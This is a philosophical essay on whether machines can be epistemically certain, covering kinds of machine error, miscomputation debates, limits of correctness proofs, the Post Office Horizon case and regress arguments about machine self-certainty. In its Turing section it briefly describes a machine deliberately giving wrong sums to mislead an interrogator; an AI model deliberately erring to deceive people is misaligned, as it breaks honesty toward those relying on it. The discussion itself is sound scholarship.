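# Can a Computer Be Certain of Anything? Machine Error, Self-Correction and Epistemic Agency

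## What is certainty, and what would a machine need to have it?

In the theory of knowledge, certainty is the highest standing a belief can have. A belief is certain when its grounds leave no possibility that it is false. Philosophers since Plato have asked whether people are ever certain in this sense, and of what. A similar question arises for computers, which follow instructions that somebody else wrote, run on hardware that can fail, and start from premises, statements that their reasoning relies on but does not establish. Several arguments from these facts are meant to show that a machine cannot be certain of anything, because it cannot verify its own workings, prove its own soundness or test the premises its makers gave it. How much these arguments establish depends a good deal on which meaning of "certain" is intended.

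### Feeling certain and being certain

Psychological certainty is complete confidence, whether or not the grounds justify it. In *Certainty*, the philosopher Andrew Moon gives the example of Fred, who is certain that all vaccines are dangerous even though he may have no good evidence. Epistemic certainty, the kind defined above, depends on the grounds and not on the confidence. Someone who has just dropped a hammer on her foot and thinks "it hurts" has about as strong a claim to it as anyone. A person can also have epistemic certainty without psychological certainty, as Fred would if his evidence settled that some vaccines are safe but he still doubted it. Moon links the two kinds with Bob Beddor's proposal that something is epistemically certain for a person exactly when that person ought to be psychologically certain of it.

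Psychological certainty is fairly easy to give a machine, at least on one account. Miloud Belkoniene and Jacques-Henri Vollet, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty*, describe how Bruno de Finetti replaced the feeling of conviction with betting behaviour. If a person thinks 80 cents is a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if Berlin is the capital of Germany, her degree of belief in that proposition is 0.8. A person who is certain would take any bet on the proposition that could bring a gain, however high the stakes. A programmer could write a program that bets this way on any proposition, including a false one. So an argument against machine certainty is only interesting if it concerns epistemic certainty.

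Descartes also spoke of moral certainty, which is enough certainty to act on in ordinary life. Baron Reed, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Certainty* (2008), points out that a morally certain belief can be false under one of Descartes' two descriptions of moral certainty. Moral certainty is therefore a standard for conduct that is weaker than epistemic certainty.

### Knowledge and probability 1

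Suppose you left your car in the car park five minutes ago. Most people would say that you know where it is, even though your evidence doesn't strictly rule out that a thief drove it away two minutes ago. Fallibilist philosophers accept that you can know this, because they think a person can know something on grounds that are compatible with its being false. Ordinary speech gives them some support. "She knows for certain" seems to add something to "she knows", and Moon reports Jason Stanley's example of John, who knows that Bush is a Republican but, because he is cautious, is somewhat uncertain of it.

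Peter Unger took the opposite view in *Ignorance* (1975). He compared "certain" with "flat". A flat surface has no bumps, so nothing could be flatter, and under a microscope practically every surface has bumps. Similarly, a certain belief involves no doubt, so nobody could be more certain of anything else. Unger thought that people who say they are certain there are automobiles are less certain of that than someone could be of his own existence. He concluded that there is next to no certainty and, since he held that knowledge requires certainty, next to no knowledge. The usual reply is that the standard shifts with the context. A microscopic dent stops an antenna from counting as straight when engineers are building a satellite, but not when someone is repairing a television. That may well be right about the English word, but it helps less with the arguments about machines, which deliberately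 use the strict standard. Reed also suspects that certainty under a relaxed standard is only moral certainty.

Certainty also differs from probability. A lottery ticket with one chance in a million of winning will almost surely lose, but its owner is not certain that it will, or she would throw it away. Even a probability of 1 does not guarantee certainty. The prices on a long restaurant bill determine the total, so the standard rules of probability assign the correct total a probability of 1 given those prices. A diner who has added the column once in her head can still reasonably have some doubt about the total.

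It is also hard to explain where a probability of 1 could come from. Reed considers the proposal that a belief *p* is certain when its probability given its grounds *j* is 1, or P(*p* | *j*) = 1. For *j* to pass that probability on to *p*, *j* must itself have probability 1, which requires further grounds, and so on without end unless some beliefs have probability 1 all by themselves. Reed finds it hard to see how any could. Timothy Williamson holds that everything a person knows has probability 1, rather trivially, because what she knows is part of her evidence. But later evidence can destroy the knowledge and lower the probability, so a probability of 1 today does not amount to lasting certainty.

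### The cogito

The standard example of a certain belief comes from René Descartes' *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641). Descartes resolved to withhold assent from any opinion he could find some reason to doubt. He might be dreaming, or a supremely powerful and cunning deceiver might be misleading him about everything. His belief that he existed survived these doubts, because a deceiver needs somebody to deceive. Whenever he thought that he existed, he did. Philosophers call this the cogito, after the Latin for "I am thinking, therefore I exist". Nobody can think "I exist" and be wrong, although Descartes did not have to exist, since he might never have been born.

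On Reed's reading, the deceiver stands for Descartes' ignorance of his own origin and of how his mind is put together. For all he knows, his mind goes wrong on even the simplest questions. Almost the same worry applies to a computer.

The cogito itself applies less well to machines. A one-line program can print "I exist", and if "I" refers to the machine, the sentence is true every time it appears. But a truth this easy to produce cannot be what made Descartes certain. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a parallel case in mathematics. If it is true, it is necessarily true, so a person who believes it on a hunch could not be mistaken. Belkoniene and Vollet use this case against accounts that define certainty simply as the impossibility of error, because mathematicians still have reasons to doubt the conjecture. To be certain, a belief needs the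 right grounds. Descartes' grounds were the clear perception of his own thinking, and whether a machine has anything similar is an open question.

Descartes believed he could be certain of more than the cogito. He argued that God exists and is no deceiver, and that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceived was therefore true. Antoine Arnauld objected that this looks circular, because Descartes seems to need clear and distinct perception to prove that God exists. Reed defends Descartes by arguing that a clear perception is certain while one is having it, and that doubt can return only when attention has moved elsewhere. An atheist can be certain of a theorem while he is looking at the proof, but he may later wonder whether his mind is reliable. Belief in a truthful God was meant to prevent that later doubt. The distinction between certainty at a moment and certainty over time matters for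 a machine that stores a result today and retrieves it next year.

Later philosophers have drawn the boundary in many places. Belkoniene and Vollet arrange the options by example. The strictest theories that allow any certainty at all admit "all bachelors are unmarried" and beliefs like the cogito, which are true because someone holds them. More generous ones add "it hurts", then "the world did not begin five minutes ago", then the parked car, and the weakest admit even the losing lottery ticket. (Wittgenstein held that some propositions are exempt from doubt because doubting itself turns on them.)

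None of these boundaries is secure. A sensible person would decline a bet in which her family is tortured to death if some bachelor turns out to be married, and some philosophers take this as evidence that she was never quite certain that all bachelors are unmarried. Beliefs about one's own experience are also open to doubt, since a person looking at a speckled hen has an experience containing a definite number of speckles but cannot tell the number just by having the experience. Reed reviews four families of definitions and concludes that no completely satisfactory account of certainty exists at present. Anyone who claims that machines fall short of certainty is therefore relying on a particular account, and on the strictest accounts people also fall short about nearly everything.

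### Correct reasoning from false premises

An argument is valid when its premises could not all be true and its conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are in fact true. Suppose a route planner stores two statements: the Mill Road bridge is open, and if the bridge is open the quickest way to the hospital crosses it. The planner derives that the quickest way crosses the bridge. The derivation is valid. If the bridge closed this morning, the argument is unsound, and the ambulance sits at a barrier although every step of the reasoning was correct. (Logicians also call a whole system of rules sound, meaning that it never proves anything false.)

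Computers are very good at checking validity, because validity depends on the form of the statements and a program can check form without any contact with the things they describe. Checking form does not establish that the premises are true. Turing (1950) saw no reason at all to suppose that machines cannot produce false statements, and remarked that a machine might do nothing but type out "0 = 1" over and over.

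Although valid arguments preserve truth, their conclusions can be much less probable than any of their premises. If an argument needs ten independent premises, each 99 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. With a hundred such premises, it falls to about 37 per cent. Reed says that one attraction of certainty is that a reasoner whose premises are certain need not keep track of this accumulating risk.

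### Program, specification, computer

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Philosophy of Computer Science*, Nicola Angius, Giuseppe Primiero and Raymond Turner use the example of a telephone app that blocks calls from call centres. It starts with the customer's wish to stop the calls. The specification then states what the app must do: keep a list of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, compare each incoming number with the list and refuse the call if it matches. The program is the set of instructions, in a programming language, that should do this. The physical computer is the telephone, with its chips and battery, which carries out the instructions.

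Each level sets the standard for the one below. A program that departs from its specification has a bug, and a computer that departs from its program malfunctions. The specification can also be wrong, if it doesn't describe what the customer wanted.

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) argue in *On malfunctioning software* that a program, unlike a computer, cannot in an important sense break down. In their example, a programmer means to write a program that multiplies two numbers but mistakenly writes one that adds them. The result is useless to the customer, but no copy has broken down, because every copy adds equally well. A screwdriver can wear out and become a worse screwdriver, but a copy of a program does not deteriorate on its own. If a cooling fan stops and the processor overheats, or a memory cell flips and produces a wrong answer, the fault lies in the hardware. Turing had earlier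 made a similar point about the abstract machines of philosophical discussion, which he called "mathematical fictions" that by definition never suffer mechanical or electrical faults.

In practice, I think, a mathematical proof about a program is not yet a proof about the phone that runs it, though one can quibble with the distinction between program and machine. James Moor denied that any program exists without some physical realization, even if only on paper, and Floridi and colleagues admit that it is debatable what to call the failure when a physical register corrupts an instruction.

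### Access to grounds, or a process that works

Internalists hold that a true belief formed in a dependable way is still unjustified if the believer has no idea why that way is dependable. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descartes’ Epistemology* (1997), Lex Newman roughly defines a theory as internalist if it requires the justifying factors to be accessible to the knower's conscious awareness, and externalist if it does not. Descartes is usually read as an internalist, since all his justifications had to take the form of ideas that he could inspect.

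The best-known externalist theory is reliabilism. In a simple version, it counts a belief as justified when the process that formed it has produced mostly true beliefs. If the process has been right 90 per cent of the time, the next belief has a 90 per cent probability of being true, whether or not the believer can defend it. Externalists can extend this to certainty, and Belkoniene and Vollet mention the view that a belief is certain when the process that formed it is maximally reliable in the circumstances.

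For an externalist, a machine could in principle meet the requirements for certainty without being able to check itself, provided that it has beliefs and its processes are reliable enough. For an internalist, the machine needs access to its grounds, and whether it can have that depends on what access means. If access means only being able to retrieve the grounds and use them, some machines already have a fair amount of it, since a computer can retrieve the steps of a proof and the error rate of a sensor. If access means conscious awareness, a machine without consciousness cannot be certain, however well it reasons.

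Reed's example shows what internalists find missing in an external guarantee. He sees what looks like a hawk from a great distance, and his guardian angel annihilates every other flying object in the area that might have fooled him. Nothing true now counts against his belief, but his view of the bird is no better than before, and he seems no closer to certainty. Engineers often do something similar. They can give a factory robot a mediocre camera and keep every confusing object off the conveyor belt, and the robot will then sort parts without a mistake. An externalist can reply that the robot is reliable only on that belt, and that nobody claimed it was reliable anywhere else.

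### Being certain, knowing and being reliable

A pocket calculator shows 5,893 for 71 × 83, which is correct. Its reliability depends on its record and construction, and means that it gives the right answer at some rate over some range of calculations and conditions. An engineer can measure that rate, and the calculator can be reliable even if it has no beliefs.

Saying that the calculator *knows* the answer is a stronger claim, because on most accounts a knower has to believe what it knows, and few people credit a calculator with beliefs. If a more complex machine does have beliefs, a fallibilist will accept that it can know things without grounds that guarantee they are true, just as you can know where you parked.

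Certainty requires grounds that leave no possibility of error, so a machine cannot be certain of a result if even one possible circuit fault has not been ruled out. If that fault is rare enough, it barely changes the machine's measured reliability, and for a fallibilist it need not rule out knowledge. An argument that a machine cannot be certain therefore does not change its error rate, and it shows that the machine lacks knowledge only if we also accept Unger's premise that knowledge requires certainty.

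## In what ways can a programmed machine be wrong?

A digital thermometer on an office wall has a sensor that measures in Fahrenheit, a program that converts the reading to Celsius, and a display that shows the result as the room's temperature. Under its specification, the program should use the standard conversion, subtracting 32, multiplying by 5 and dividing by 9. At 77°F, the thermometer should show 25°C.

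Suppose a machine shows 9 after its program worked out 25. The memory held 25 in binary as 11001 (a sixteen, an eight and a one), but an electrical disturbance flipped the leading digit and left 01001, which is 9. This is an operational error, because the machine failed to carry out its program.

Now suppose the circuits are fine but the programmer used the mental arithmetic rule of thumb of subtracting 30 and halving. The display shows 23.5. The machine carried out its program exactly, but the program does not meet its specification, so this is a program error.

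Finally, suppose the program and the circuits both work correctly, but somebody mounted the device above a radiator, so the display shows 25 when the room is at 20. This is a factual error because the device relies on the premise that the air at the sensor is as warm as the air in the rest of the room, and here that premise is false. If the makers built the premise into the machine, this is also a programmed error, like the one from the rule of thumb, since the machine goes wrong by following its program. A factual error caused by a user typing in a wrong number is not a programmed error.

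The display alone doesn't show which kind of error has occurred, or whether there is one. At 50°F the rule of thumb gives 10, exactly the right answer, so a tester who tries only that temperature will find nothing wrong. Errors can also partly cancel each other out. Above the radiator, the badly programmed thermometer shows 23.5, closer to the true 20 than the 25 shown by a correctly programmed one.

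The argument that a machine cannot be certain because it cannot rule out a fault in its own circuits concerns only operational errors. Even if it succeeds, a machine with perfect circuits could still be wrong because its program is incorrect or its sensor is badly placed.

### Turing on machines that make mistakes

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, discussed the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. He took it to be about his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator could supposedly identify the machine by setting it sums, because it would be too accurate. Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes in the sums, chosen to confuse the interrogator, and that a real mechanical fault would probably show up as a poor choice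 of mistake.

Near the beginning of the paper, Turing gives a sample exchange in which the respondent is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about 30 seconds, and answers 105,621. The correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error at that point, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether he intended it.

Turing thought that the claim that machines cannot make mistakes confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes the machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine outputs a false proposition, which can happen only when someone has attached a meaning to the output. For example, the numeral 25 on a display is neither true nor false by itself. If the sensor is above a radiator, the reading is true when labelled "temperature at the sensor" but false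 when labelled "room temperature".

These two kinds of error overlap because an error of functioning can cause an error of conclusion. In the thermometer, the flipped digit is an error of functioning, and the resulting 9 on the display is an error of conclusion. The rule of thumb and the radiator produce errors of conclusion without any error of functioning, and Turing had no separate names for these two cases.

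Turing's own examples are a little hard to fit into any classification of errors. He expected a machine that reasons by scientific induction, generalising from cases it has observed, to reach false conclusions occasionally. He also observes that most English children decide that everybody speaks English. A machine fed only on English conversations might conclude the same, even though every input was accurate and the program met its specification. We can still call this a factual error if we say that the method relies on the premise that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. The wrong sum that a machine gives deliberately in the imitation game is harder to classify, because no circuit failed, no premise was false, and the program met its specification. It is an error only if we judge it as arithmetic rather than as a move in the game.

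### Where the classifications agree

Later writers have classified these errors in several ways, and no single source fixes the terms. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify the ways a computing system can get a computation wrong, and argue that malfunction, as philosophers of technology usually understand it, is only one of them. They separate errors of functioning from errors of design, a distinction that Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, traces to Turing. The rule of thumb in the thermometer is an error of design. The radiator case is one too if the designer never considered where people would hang the device, but it is hard to blame the design if an office manager ignored the instructions.

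The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini has a heading for that case. Dewhurst lists five standards against which, according to Piccinini, a computation can go wrong. In terms of the thermometer, they run roughly as follows:

- the designer's intentions: the design could never have done the job;
- the designer's blueprint: the factory fitted the wrong sensor;
- the machine as built: a memory cell flipped;
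- the programming: somebody wrote the rule of thumb;
- the usage: somebody hung the device above a radiator.

In *A Taxonomy of Errors for Information Systems*, Primiero aims to cover human reasoning as well as computers. He starts from a goal and a procedure for reaching it, and distinguishes mistakes, failures and slips. Mistakes are conceptual. Somebody has defined the goal badly or is using an old method on a new kind of problem. Failures are procedural and include choosing a bad rule and applying a good rule to the wrong data. A slip is the faulty execution of a procedure that was right for the goal. Primiero thinks slips are the easiest to correct, because the system already contains the means of correcting them. A mistake may require a redesign, since rerunning the procedure from the same bad definition will not show what went wrong.

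Applied to the thermometer, the schemes come out roughly like this:

| Case | Turing | Fresco and Primiero | Primiero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped digit | functioning, and also conclusion | functioning | slip |
| Subtract 30 and halve | conclusion | design | failure (bad rule) |
| Sensor above a radiator | conclusion | design, if the designer overlooked it | failure (wrong data) |

The classifications agree most about the flipped digit. None has a main heading for the radiator case, in which a machine meets its specification but its output about the world is false, although this kind of error matters most to someone asking whether a machine can be certain of anything outside itself. This is probably because the classifications were made for other purposes. Someone repairing a system needs to know which part to change, and for that purpose a bad rule and a bad reading may belong together.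 Horner and Symons (2019), in *Understanding Error Rates in Software Engineering*, compare Primiero's scheme with a classification drawn from experience. Primiero's is finer-grained and rests on an explicit model of computation, so one might expect it to be more useful for reducing errors, but they regard this as ultimately an empirical question.

### Whose error is a programmed error?

*Mechanistic miscomputation* (Dewhurst, 2014) argues that a thermometer does nothing wrong when it applies an incorrect formula written by its programmer. The argument uses the mechanistic account of computation, on which a computer is a mechanism whose parts transform strings of digits according to a rule. On this view, the thermometer has no access to what the programmer wanted. It was given the rule "subtract 30 and halve" and applied it, so the error is the programmer's. Floridi and colleagues similarly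 hold that only the designer can be responsible for such an error in software.

In 2014 Dewhurst allowed that a physical fault could make a machine miscompute, but by 2020 he had concluded that, strictly speaking, there is no such thing as miscomputation. His example is an AND gate, a component that should give a high output only when both of its inputs are high. Suppose each input is either 0 or 5 volts and the gate gives a high output when the two add up to more than 7.5 volts, which requires two high inputs. If the gate ages and its threshold drifts down to 2.5 volts, one high input is enough, and the gate now computes OR. Dewhurst accepts that the gate has malfunctioned as a component. But on his view, a gate follows a rule just by responding to voltages as its physical structure dictates. The structure has changed, so the rule has changed, and the gate follows the new rule perfectly.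 If instead the machine overheats and catches fire, it has stopped computing and so cannot be computing wrongly. He argues that every apparent miscomputation is either a person's mistake or a physical change.

Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, had already given an account that resists this conclusion. He holds that to miscompute is to compute in a way that violates a norm. He agrees that a machine with a dead battery isn't miscomputing, but a full description of the aged gate has to mention both what it actually computes, OR, and what it ought to compute, AND. Miscomputation is the mismatch between the two. The gate's physical structure determines what it actually computes, while what it ought to compute depends on facts outside the gate, such as what its designers intended.

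Piccinini defends the idea from practice. Piccinini, in *The Importance of Miscomputation*, points to Intel's Pentium processor, which the company eventually recalled because of a bug in its division circuits. Asked to divide 4,195,835 by 3,145,727, an affected chip gave about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. The cause was a set of entries missing from a table built into the chip. No component had worn out or failed, and every affected chip did what its builders had made it do. Dewhurst would have to say that the chips computed correctly, relative to the table they had. Piccinini thinks that an adequate account of computation should be able to say what Intel was so anxious to avoid. (The case also shows that a design error can sit in the hardware, so the line between operational and program errors is not the line between hardware and software.)

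Dewhurst and Tucker agree on everything that happens in the gate. Dewhurst even allows that mismatches of Tucker's kind explain what people usually call miscomputation. But he wants to keep the word "computation" for what the mechanism actually does, and he worries that using one name for so many faults will hide their need for different repairs. His worry is reasonable, but the dispute still seems largely verbal.

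Tucker's account does have one advantage for the study of error. It makes the standard explicit, and standards can conflict. A machine with a computer virus is malfunctioning by its owner's standard but working very well by the standard of the virus's author.

This does little to make a machine certain, because a machine can be wrong without miscomputing. The thermometer above the radiator shows 23.5 in a room at 25, and it misleads anyone who relies on it even if it computes correctly. Piccinini notes that a system can compute correctly while it manipulates misrepresentations. Tracing an error to the programmer settles who should answer for it, but the output is still false, just as a pupil who copies a wrong date from a textbook has a false belief, though we may blame only the textbook's author.

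### What a proof of correctness covers

For some programs, computer scientists can do better than test and hope. They can prove that the program meets its specification. The method goes back to work by Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare in the 1960s, and *The Role of Error in Computer Science* (1989) explains its basic notation, {P} S {Q}. This means that if the computer executes the instruction S in a state that P describes, and S finishes, then the computer will be in a state that Q describes. (Whether S does finish needs a separate proof.)

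The thermometer's conversion makes a short example. The claim to prove is

{F = 77} C := (F − 32) × 5/9 {C = 25}

where ":=" means "store this value in". The rule for such instructions is to take the final condition, C = 25, and replace C with the expression that the instruction stores in it. This gives (F − 32) × 5/9 = 25. Since that equation holds when F is 77, the claim follows. A proof that covers every temperature works in the same way.

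Anyone can prove the following claim just as easily:

{F = 77} C := (F − 30)/2 {C = 23.5}

If the person who wrote the specification had also believed the rule of thumb, the bad program would have a valid proof of correctness.

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) builds a general argument on this point. Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, was addressing a symposium on unintentional nuclear war when the United States was planning a missile defence system that would need an estimated ten million lines of code. Verifiers could then handle programs of up to several hundred lines. But Smith's main argument does not depend on the size of the program, and better tools would not answer it.

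A specification is itself a formal text, often a very complicated one, and the people who write it can get it wrong. Smith imagines a program that should split a number C into factors, with the specification that it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. The programmer proves that the program meets the specification, then tries it on 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification because nobody excluded 1. If the programmer rules out 1 and tries again, the program may return −1 and −14. In both cases the program is useless even though the proof is correct. Smith therefore thought that computer scientists should call the result "relative consistency" instead of correctness, since they have shown only that two descriptions of much the same sort are compatible.

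Writing a complete specification is harder than it looks. Smith asks what a buyer would have to put in a contract for a refrigerator. It should, for example, keep its contents between 3 and 6 degrees and cost less than 100 dollars to make, but it should also not weigh more than a ton or fling projectiles across the kitchen, and no buyer would think of writing that down. Floridi and colleagues describe a real case in software, a 2008 update to the online game EVE Online that used a file with the same name as one the operating system needed in order to start. Several thousand computers would not start up afterwards. They argue that the harms an artefact should avoid cannot all be written into its function, because the list has no natural end.

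The second part of Smith's argument is that programmers write both the program and the specification in terms of a model, a simplified picture that keeps some features of the world and leaves out the rest. For example, a traffic model may identify vehicles by the metal in them and so miss bicycles. A proof can show that the program is consistent with the model, but not that the model fits the world. A simulation can't show this either, because its makers build it from the same kind of model.

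Smith's leading example is a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The radar was picking up its own signal reflected from the risen moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Officers at an informal conference doubted the alarm, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and no one launched missiles in response. In Smith's view, a proof of correctness would have given no reason to expect the problem to come to light, because the program had not failed in terms of its model.

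Other false alarms he mentions had different causes. In one, a faulty chip put random digits into the count of incoming missiles, which was an operational error. In another, an operator loaded a training tape of a simulated Soviet attack on a computer that then happened to go into service as a replacement. The computer processed the tape correctly, but the input was false.

Smith thought proofs were very useful, mainly because trying to construct one forces people to make the model explicit and exposes many bugs. He also thought people face the same problem as computers, since human reasoning relies on partial models too. One can object that he makes the gap between model and world sound more mysterious than it is, since scientists test models against observations all the time. But observations can support a model without proving that it fits the world, so Smith's conclusion still holds as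 it applies here. A proof can rule out program errors relative to a specification, but not factual errors.

The philosopher James Fetzer made a related argument about the machine itself in 1988. The proof above assumes that when the instruction stores a value in C, the value stays there. This is true by definition for an abstract machine, but for a physical machine it is a claim about cause and effect, which people can support only by observing how such machines behave. If a memory cell in the thermometer flips, the display shows 9 even though the proof contains no mistake. Engineers can usefully extend the proof to a mathematical description of the chip, but they then have to ask whether the silicon fits that description.

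On Smith and Fetzer's arguments, then, a person who checks the proof can perhaps be certain that the program meets the specification, if the proof is short enough to keep in mind all at once. But the proof cannot make her certain that this thermometer on this wall is showing the temperature of the room.

### The Post Office Horizon case

For years, British courts trusted one computer system's records far too much. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Independent subpostmasters ran most of these branches, and when Horizon recorded more cash than they had in the safe, the Post Office usually required them to pay the difference. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

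Some of the money that Horizon showed as missing had never existed. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not clear, and each further press of Enter recorded the transfer again. Horizon ended up with four transfers totalling £32,000, which left an apparent shortfall of £24,000. The error was in the program. The hardware did not have to fail, because the machines produced the false figure by following the software's instructions.

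The law made such errors hard to expose. Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who wanted to rely on a computer record had to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts then presumed that a computer was in order unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant had to produce that evidence, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs. The old requirement might not have been enough either if lawyers had taken "operating properly" to mean that nothing was broken, because a thermometer that subtracts 30 and halves would meet that standard.

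The presumption also made the reasoning in some trials close to circular. Horizon's own balance was the main evidence that money was missing, and courts accepted that balance mainly because they presumed Horizon worked. An independent count of transactions or a look at the logs could have tested the balance. Many subpostmasters asked for checks like these and did not get them.

In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that its original version was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining ones in England, Wales and Northern Ireland by statute.

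Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could produce errors, but the Post Office still maintained the fiction that its data were always accurate. He could not rule out that the affair had led to 13 suicides. In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice began collecting evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers are working properly.

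## Does a machine need endless checks before it can be certain?

An independent count of the cash at Dalmellington would have exposed Horizon's false figure. But people can miscount, so a cautious auditor might ask for a second count to check the first, and a third to check the second. In practice auditors stop after one or two, because each check makes an undetected error less likely. Someone who wants epistemic certainty cannot stop there, because the last check might be faulty and has not itself been checked. This is the regress of checks, in which every check needs another to confirm it.

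Gilbert Caplain and Catherine Reason have both used a problem of this kind to argue that a computer cannot be certain that it is conscious, something most people find very hard to doubt about themselves. Reason also concludes that human minds are not wholly physical. The published objections below are attributed either to a named critic or to Reason's readers, as she reports them. The rest are the present author's.

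### Caplain's automaton

Caplain published his argument in 1995 in *Mind <> Computer*, a special issue of the computing journal Informatica. Bojadžiev's *Is Consciousness not a Computational Property?* (2000) quotes its central steps from a later reprint. Caplain starts from the claim that whenever a being is conscious, it can know for sure that there is a conscious impression. He adds that people rightly treat some truths, such as their own existence and that of the outside world, as evident without clearly knowing how they came to know them. He thought that a being that can know such things can also check its own knowledge, an ability he called reflexivity.

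Now suppose that some automaton is conscious. Let S be the set of everything it is certain of, all recorded by the same method, and let T be the statement that everything in S is true. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. A conscious automaton can check its own knowledge, so it is certain of T, and T is itself in S.
2. The automaton needs a guarantee that T is true. It cannot get one by some other means, because to infer T that way it would already have to know T.
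3. The only guarantee left is that T is on record in S, so having T on record must be enough.
4. By what Caplain calls the cognitive separation principle, having T on record is never enough.
5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so an automaton cannot check its own knowledge in the way that every conscious being can. No automaton is conscious.

Cognitive separation is plausible in everyday cases. If a shop's ledger ends with "every entry in this ledger is correct", that line doesn't make the ledger more credible, because a careless bookkeeper could have written it too. An inspector has to look at the shop and how the bookkeeper works, as well as the ledger. Caplain stated the principle for a conscious observer inspecting an automaton, then applied it to an automaton inspecting itself.

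Caplain thought the separation between a record and the thing recorded does not extend to consciousness. A conscious being builds its knowledge of reality only from conscious impressions, but can still be sure of some of it. He did not rule out conscious machines altogether. A brain developing in the womb somehow becomes conscious, and engineers might start a similar process by building and programming an automaton. Strictly speaking, the consciousness would then have emerged in connection with the automaton and would not be contained in its computation. In Informatica, he called this view "weak dualism", meaning that the physics and cybernetics of his day could not fully account for conscious phenomena.

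### Bojadžiev's objections

Bojadžiev, a researcher at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, thought step 3 was the weakest step in Caplain's argument. Caplain never shows how having T on record would guarantee that T is true, but argues that it must because nothing else could. Similarly, someone locked out of a house with one key in her pocket cannot conclude that the key fits, because she may have no way to get in.

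Caplain's argument can be partly repaired. He assumes for the sake of argument that the automaton is conscious, and he believes that conscious beings have the guarantee, so it follows that the automaton has it too. But the repaired argument needs conscious beings to have a guarantee covering everything they are certain of, which is far more than being sure that there is a conscious impression right now. Few people would claim such a guarantee. If a person can be certain of one or two things without it, perhaps an automaton can too, and then T need not be in S.

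Bojadžiev also objects that Caplain's argument is not specific to automata. It uses none of the features that define them, such as a fixed number of internal states, so the same steps would apply to any being that records information, including a person. Caplain avoids this conclusion only by stating cognitive separation for automata and exempting consciousness, which Bojadžiev complains decides the matter in advance. He suspects that automata and people are in much the same position, since both accept what seems evident, or the simplest explanation, and revise it when they have to.

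Bojadžiev is more hopeful about machines that record facts about themselves. A person who says "I can speak" makes the statement true by saying it, and he thinks it is possible to build a recording process that supplies only true information about itself. He concedes that the process could not prove its accuracy by recording that it was accurate, just as a man who talks only about himself can still lie. A record that was always true would not be enough for certainty either, as the program that prints "I exist" showed.

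Caplain replied in the same issue of the journal. Reason (2016) cites both the reply and his original paper for his view that he had given only an outline and that some of the ideas needed more work. She set out to do that work in *Consciousness is Not a Physically Provable Property*.

### Reason's Argument A

Reason, an independent researcher in London, thinks Caplain's argument establishes something subtler than he claimed, namely that a computer might be conscious but could never be certain of this by computation alone. She defines self-certainty as the capacity to verify with certainty that one is conscious. In her sense, a machine is certain of a statement only if it can determine that the statement is certainly true, so feeling certain is not enough. Her standard for consciousness is much less demanding, since any experience counts, even a lucid dream.

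Call the machine M, and let its task be to answer the question "Am I conscious?" Reason's Argument A has five steps:

1. Let E be 1 if conscious experience is present while M works on the question, and 0 if it is not. M's answer, X, should be YES if E is 1, and NO if E is 0 or if M cannot tell. Some computation P produces the answer, so X = P(E).
2. The answer is only as good as P. There could be a malformed computation, BadP, that answers YES when there is no experience: BadP(0) = YES.
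3. M therefore needs another computation, P′, to examine P and return YES if P is accurate: X′ = P′(P).
4. P′ could be malformed too, so M needs a P″ to examine P′, and so on without end.
5. So no computation can establish for certain that P is accurate, and M cannot be certain of the value of E.

Having P check itself does not help, because P would then be working on a different input, and it could be right about one and wrong about the other. A program that prints YES for every input will also print YES when asked whether it is accurate.

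Argument A on its own shows only that M's answer might be wrong. To conclude that M cannot be certain, Reason adds two assumptions. M can reason deductively as well as a human being, and M is honest, meaning that no built-in bias prevents it from following ordinary rules of inference. Reason makes these assumptions to exclude a conscious machine that reaches certainty by reasoning badly. A machine that meets them can work through Argument A and deduce that it can never be certain it is conscious. M does not have to know that it is a computer, as long as it cannot establish with certainty that it is not one.

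Reason holds that people do have self-certainty. Suppose every human mental process supervened on some computation, meaning that two people with the same computations would have to have the same minds. People would then be machines like M and lack self-certainty. Reason concludes that human minds must involve something that is not computational.

Reason (2017), in *A Theoretical Solution of the Mind-Body Problem*, compares the argument to Descartes' deceiver, but extends the doubt from the outside world to introspection. She also compares the regress to Münchhausen's trilemma, which holds that any attempt to justify a belief goes on forever, goes round in a circle, or stops at something unjustified. But philosophers usually take the trilemma to be a problem for anyone who holds beliefs, so Reason has to explain why people escape it and machines do not.

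### From computers to brains

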